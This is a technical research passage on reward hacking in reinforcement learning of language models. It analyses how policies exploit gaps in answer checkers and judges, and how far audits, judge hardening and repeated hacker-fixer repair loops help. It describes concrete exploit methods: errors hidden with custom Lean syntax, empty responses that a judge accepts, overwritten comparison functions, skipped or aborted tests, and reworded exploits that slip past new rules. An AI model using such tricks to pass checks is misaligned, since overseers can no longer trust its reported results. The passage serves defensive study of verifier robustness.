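For a one-in-a-million trigger and 4,096 rollouts per step, the expected wait is 1/0.004096, or about 244 steps. An exploit can therefore start late even if the policy has not become better at finding gaps. The wait varies a lot by chance. The same trigger has a 37% chance of not appearing by step 244 and a 5% chance of not appearing by step 730, so it could first appear hundreds of steps apart in two identical runs. The exploit becomes visible later still, once training has made the trigger common.

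The same arithmetic limits what a clean run can rule out. A trigger with a probability of about 3/R per rollout has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a run of R rollouts. That probability is one in 3 million for the longer JustRL run, which had 9.0 million rollouts, and one in 4,300 for Zhang's 800-step runs, which had about 12,800 rollouts each.

### A bound from software reliability

*A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) gives a worst-case bound on how often a program will fail after a period of use and repair. The bound also applies to answer checkers.

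Imagine a checker with N_g gaps, and an engineer who repairs each gap the first time a rollout triggers it. If a trigger has probability x per rollout, its gap is still open after t rollouts only if none of them contained the trigger. The chance of that is (1 − x)^t, or about exp(−xt). The chance that the gap is still open and the next rollout reveals it is therefore

x · exp(−xt)

This is small for a common trigger, because the engineer has almost certainly repaired the gap already, and small for a very rare one, because it hardly ever appears. The derivative is exp(−xt)(1 − xt), which is zero at x = 1/t. There the expression reaches its maximum, 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718. No gap can contribute more than that, so the rate of new discoveries after t rollouts is at most

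N_g/(e·t)

With 20 gaps and a million rollouts, this limit is 7.4 discoveries per million further rollouts, or about one per 33 steps at 4,096 rollouts per step. After ten million rollouts, the limit falls to one per 330 steps.

The bound doesn't depend on how rare the triggers are, which is useful because nobody can measure the probability of an unknown trigger. But it is pessimistic, because after a million rollouts the discovery rate reaches the bound only if all 20 triggers have a probability of one in a million. If two have a probability of one in ten, two of one in 100, and so on down to one in ten billion, the rate at that point is about one discovery per 260 steps.

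In this model, patching converges in that discoveries become rarer, but the limit never reaches zero. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, also calculated the worst-case chance that a program will run without failure for as long again as it has already been used. That chance is 75% for a program that began with one fault, 24% for one that began with five, and 0.3% for one that began with 20.

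A period without new exploits after a repair is therefore weak evidence that no gaps remain, especially if the period is short. The Meituan team repaired its proof checker at step 80 and measured the results 16 steps later. If the checker had one other gap, of the worst possible rarity, the formula gives a 93% chance that the gap's trigger would not have appeared in those 16 steps.

### How training breaks the assumptions

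The bound assumes that each trigger keeps the same probability, that engineers repair a gap as soon as it causes a failure, and that repairs don't affect other gaps. These assumptions are often reasonable for ordinary software, whose users gain nothing from its faults. None of them holds reliably in reinforcement learning, where the policy earns rewards from the checker's gaps.

The probabilities change because training makes rewarded triggers more common and makes new behavior possible. The LongCat policy hid errors by adding its own syntax to Lean, which a model that could barely write Lean would almost never do. The probability of a trigger like that might stay at one in a trillion for hundreds of steps and then rise to one in 100,000, so the early rollouts would hardly have tested the checker against it.

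Exploits can also go unnoticed. Bishop and Bloomfield account for this by assuming that each fault causes d failures before anyone repairs it, which raises the bound to N_g·d/(e·t). In training, d can be large because nobody reads most of the responses. If engineers repaired each of the 20 gaps only after 1,000 rewarded exploits, the bound after a million rollouts would be about 30 false positives per step.

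Finally, repairs can add gaps. Huang and colleagues added a judge to recover correct answers, and the policy exploited it. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), language models wrote extra tests to close gaps in programming tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the known correct program. The repair procedure could catch these false negatives by running each new test on that program first. A repair that creates a false positive is harder to catch, because someone must think of a wrong answer it would accept. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that their bound fails if more faults turn up than originally estimated.

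### When accepted errors take a growing share

The reliability bound covers how often gaps turn up, but not how quickly an exploit spreads afterwards. Moya and colleagues model the spread by dividing responses into correct ones, wrong ones that the checker accepts, and rejected ones. Let q be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is the direction in which a change to the policy's parameters increases that logarithm fastest. Then q grows if

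(s_wrong − s_correct) · (s_correct − s_rejected) + q × |s_wrong − s_correct|² > 0

where "wrong" means wrong but accepted. The first term is positive if the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct answers. It can also be negative, which slows or reverses the growth. The second term is never negative, and it increases with q because accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the rewards.

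In the simplest case, one problem has one response of each kind, and the policy has a separate adjustable score for each response. The first term is then −1 and the squared distance is 2, so the condition becomes 2q − 1 > 0. Accepted errors become more common relative to correct responses if they make up more than half of accepted responses. On a problem that the policy solves once in 1,000 attempts, a trigger that appears twice in 1,000 attempts would be enough. In a real network the responses share parameters, so the threshold can be much higher or lower and can change during training.

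Accuracy can rise even as errors make up a growing share of accepted responses, because the total number of accepted responses also grows. In a small simulation by Moya and colleagues, accuracy rose when errors made up 10% of accepted responses at the start and fell throughout when they made up 50%. At 30%, it first rose and then fell. So accuracy can decline late in training because of a gap in the checker that the policy has used since the start.

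The analysis treats training as a smooth process with exact gradients, whereas real training takes finite steps based on samples. It also assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer, which is unrealistic for mathematics. Without that assumption, the growth condition still holds if "correct" means correct and accepted, but the conclusions about overall accuracy may not. The checker and the set of problems also stay fixed, so the model describes the period between two repairs, not a series of repairs.

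### Why engineers need audits

Engineers can repair a gap promptly only if they know that the policy is using it, and they can't be sure of learning this from the training record alone. The proof by Moya and colleagues compares two runs with the same random choices. Every accepted answer is correct in the first run and some are wrong in the second, but the checker gives the same rewards in both. The policy therefore gets the same updates, and the two training records are identical, including every gradient and parameter.

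Even when errors are known to exist, the record can't show for certain which accepted answers are wrong, and no adjustment based only on it is certain to reduce the errors without also reducing correct answers.

The proof does not cover anyone who uses other knowledge, as the Meituan team did. The jump in pass rate could also have meant that the policy had suddenly learned something, so the team had to look at the policy's proofs to find out.

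Moya and colleagues tested audits by training a 500-million-parameter Qwen model to replace digits according to a set of rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the others wrong. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. In other runs, the researchers checked some or all of the accepted answers in full and used the results to correct each update, which pushed the policy away from wrong answers that the checker accepted without slowing the rise in the acceptance rate. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

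This result is strong, but the conditions were favorable. The audits were always right, and 30% of the model's initial training examples contained the error, so there were plenty of errors to find.

If engineers audit only a random share a of accepted answers and repair every gap they find, the reliability bound on false positives rises to roughly N_g/(a·e·t) per rollout. With 20 gaps and 4,096 rollouts per step, auditing 1% of accepted answers allows up to three false positives per step after a million rollouts, compared with one per 33 steps with complete auditing. At a 50% pass rate, auditing 1% still means about 20 audits per step. A team would probably have to give most of these audits to a language model, which can also make mistakes.

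### Hardening a judge and training against it

Gupta and Joshi's survey found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. None of the seven repaired a naturally occurring gap in a hand-written math answer checker. The survey also found no defence shown to handle random errors, systematic errors and exploits together.

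Some results in the survey are encouraging but cover only part of the problem. In one study, hardening the graders of tasks that use software tools cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate, but the study evaluated models that had already been trained. Zhang found that repairing the 18 worst sets of programming tests would remove about half of the wrongly accepted programs. Methods that correct the training update for known error rates gave modest gains with real checkers, but nobody had tried them against an exploit.

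The most direct test of hardening in mathematical training used a language-model judge. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, searched for short strings that a model is fairly likely to write and that a judge accepts in place of an answer. They then fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge on 10,000 examples, half of which it should accept. The other half included the discovered strings and ordinary wrong answers. They used GRPO to train a 500-million-parameter policy against each judge, original and hardened, with ten random seeds per judge.

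| Training problems | Judge | Mean false positives per run | Median | Runs with 200 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Original | 655 | 168 | 5 of 10 |
| MATH | Hardened | 42 | 40 | 0 of 10 |
| GSM8K, school word problems | Original | 665 | 86 | 3 of 10 |
| GSM8K, school word problems | Hardened | 27 | 17 | 0 of 10 |

Each run produced 8,000 responses, and Li and colleagues counted a run as collapsed if it reached 200 false positives. That threshold is low, but the worst run had 5,629. The hardened judge prevented every collapse of this kind.

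Fine-tuning the judge on one set of triggers also made it stricter about empty responses, an exploit that the search had not targeted. Empty responses made up about 88% of the original judge's false positives. Across the two datasets, the original judge rewarded 11,594 of them and the hardened judge rewarded 74.

Li and colleagues also looked for new triggers by repeating the search with a different random seed on two smaller, unhardened models. They kept 3,954 strings that the first search had missed. For 8.75% to 31% of prompts, at least one of these strings worked on the hardened judge, depending on the judge and its training. For the judge from the training runs, the figure was 10.25%, compared with 0.42% in an earlier test with other strings.

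Gupta and Joshi correctly cite the same range as evidence that hardening is incomplete. But the range counts a pass by any of nearly 4,000 strings, and different strings may have worked on different prompts, so it doesn't mean that a policy could learn one string and pass 31% of the time. When Li and colleagues searched the hardened 30-billion-parameter judge directly, they found no working trigger in 807 tests.

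The training runs are reassuring only about common triggers. The 20 runs with the hardened judge produced 160,000 responses in total, so a trigger that occurs once in a million responses had about a 15% chance of appearing at all. Li and colleagues also tested only one round of patching. They didn't harden the judge again with the new strings, so the experiment can't show whether further rounds would converge.

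Another of their results suggests that more patches can make a judge worse. They hardened a Llama-based judge with different selections of known triggers, then tested it on others. The unhardened judge accepted at least one new trigger on 30.4% of prompts. Fine-tuning on ten triggers chosen to cover nine types cut this to 4.0%, while fine-tuning on 50, most of them from two types, raised it to 99.9%. The range of triggers mattered more than their number, though each figure comes from a single fine-tuning run and a Qwen-based judge showed no such effect.

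These results may not carry over to rule-based code. Fine-tuning changes many of a model's judgments at once, so it can close gaps that nobody targeted or open new ones. An edit to a program affects only the inputs that reach the edited code. A programmer can also keep a test for each repaired gap and run it after every later change. Rule-based repairs are therefore more predictable, but usually narrower. For example, a rule that rejects a lone brace won't reject a lone bracket unless the programmer thinks of both.

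### Repeated patching of hand-written code

Better evidence about rule-based code comes from tests of computer tasks, where researchers have automated both attack and repair. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) used one copy of a language model to attack a checker, another to repair it, and an honest solution to confirm that the repaired checker still accepted correct work.

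One direct test of patching used KernelBench, in which models write fast programs for graphics processors. One checker serves every task, as a math answer checker does. Before the repairs, a stronger model succeeded in 62% of attempts using known exploits and 76% using its own attacks. From the eighth round onward, both figures were zero.

This apparent convergence is uncertain for two reasons. The researchers collected the test attacks once and replayed them against each version, so they could not adapt to the repairs. The model inside the loop was also still finding new exploits when the run stopped after 14 rounds.

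The repairs also made the checker too strict. In several versions, including the last, it rejected every honest solution from the stronger model because a repair had blocked a standard way of submitting programs. The loop didn't detect this because the reference solution used to test the repairs was submitted differently. After the researchers relaxed the excessive rules, the final checker accepted 98% of honest solutions and still blocked all the test attacks.

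On 77 more varied tasks from Terminal Bench, which tests command-line work, the stronger model's attack rate fell only from 39% to 17%, and acceptance of its honest attempts fell from 76% to 65%. Some gaps could not be fixed within the checker. For example, one task required overwriting a file several times before deleting it, but the checker could not distinguish this from ordinary deletion.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test with new attacks on each version of a checker. They used Claude Opus 5 to attack the checkers for 102 Terminal Bench tasks and a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to repair them.

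| State of the checkers | Attacks without the checker's code | Attacks with the code | Honest attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Isolated from the model's workspace | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds of repair | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 10 rounds | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

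Repair clearly helped and did little harm to honest work. But without the code, the attack rate fell by 17 points in the first five rounds and only one point in the next ten. It seems to have levelled off near 12%, perhaps because the weaker model could no longer find the gaps that Opus 5 was using. With the code, attacks were still becoming less successful at round 15, but most still worked.

The same study repeated the KernelBench test with a new set of repairs. Opus 5 failed in every attack when it couldn't see the checker's code and succeeded in 81% of attacks when it could. A checker can therefore resist every attack from one attacker and still have gaps that another can use. A policy in training doesn't normally see the code, but Math-Verify and several other math checkers are public, so a model could have read their code during earlier training.

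Repeated repair worked better than repairing once. Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks on each isolated checker, then made a single repair with the same safeguards. Attacks made with access to the code still worked 83.3% of the time after that repair, compared with 63.1% after the repeated cycle. In one task, for example, later gaps mattered only after earlier repairs had blocked easier attacks. The attacker disabled a comparison function from a software library, so the repair model wrote its own. The attacker overwrote that one, and the repair model moved the comparison into the main code. Later attacks invented answers for the test cases, skipped tests or stopped the program early. Opus 5 failed in all three attempts on the final version but succeeded in all three on the version repaired once.

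Neither study trained a policy against the repaired checkers. A model told to attack a checker also tests it differently than a policy in training does. The attacker looks for gaps deliberately but makes only a few attempts, whereas the policy meets gaps by accident over millions of attempts, and training reinforces those that succeed. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), an account of training a model called MiMo, suggests that deliberate search can be more thorough. A search of software-repair tasks found many exploits that the developers had not seen during training, and further checks repeatedly exposed more.

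### Reasons to expect convergence

A checker is a finite program, so it has a finite number of faults, and each sound repair removes one. This is not very reassuring, because a checker that relies on SymPy and a LaTeX parser depends on far more code than its own few hundred lines, and the reliability bound falls slowly even when the number of faults is fixed. Some gaps, such as the one in the train-puzzle checker, are also not coding errors.

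The argument is much stronger for narrow answer types. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a programmer can run the equivalence test on all one million pairs of response and reference, and confirm that it accepts only the 1,000 matching pairs. That stage then has no false positives for later training to exploit. But this works only if the training set is restricted to such answers, and the programmer can't test extraction exhaustively, because responses are free text.

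Some repairs also close a whole class of gaps, including ones nobody has found. Renaming the trains, for example, defeated every list of names. Isolating the Terminal Bench checkers cut Opus 5's success rate with publicly known attacks from 95.4% to 18.3%, before any individual gap was repaired. When Zeng and colleagues left out isolation but kept the rest of the cycle, those attacks still worked 82.0% of the time. This is the best evidence that a design change can do more than a long list of patches. But isolation hardly helped against a model that could read the code, so closing one class of gaps can leave many others open.

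### Reasons to expect only delay

Repairs tend to remove the most common triggers first, so the rarer ones remain for longer runs to find. For example, a checker might have four gaps, each ten times harder to trigger than the last, and grade 4,096 policy rollouts per step.

| Probability of the trigger per rollout | Expected first appearance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Step 24 |
| 1 in 1 million | Step 244 |
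| 1 in 10 million | Step 2,441 |
| 1 in 100 million | Step 24,414 |

Here, patching only postpones the next exploit, but each delay is ten times as long as the last. That may be enough in practice, since a checker only has to last until training ends. After engineers fix the first three gaps, a run of 5,000 steps has about a 19% chance of hitting the fourth. With ten times as many rollouts per step, the chance is 87%. A checker that was good enough for one run may therefore fail in a larger one with the same code.

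A stronger policy can have the same effect as a longer run if it is more likely to produce a complicated trigger. Engineers can use strong models to search for gaps too. Zeng and colleagues offer some support for this approach, since a weaker model's repairs reduced a stronger model's attacks. But some attacks remained, which shows that seeing the code does not fully make up for being the weaker model. Using the strongest available model would presumably help, but it can still miss what a policy finds in millions of rollouts.

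The most direct evidence for delay comes from *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), which trained models in five simulated environments, including ones about pharmaceutical patents and credit cards. The researchers added rules during training as the models found loopholes. When they extended training from 10 iterations to 100, loopholes kept accumulating to the end. Many of the new rules blocked only the wording of an exploit, so the models reworded it and kept using the same mechanism.

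Those environments are much more open-ended than a comparison between two numbers, so new loopholes are unlikely to appear in a math checker at the same rate. But programmers can make the same mistake in code, for example by forbidding particular commands in a Lean file instead of checking that Lean has processed the right theorem.
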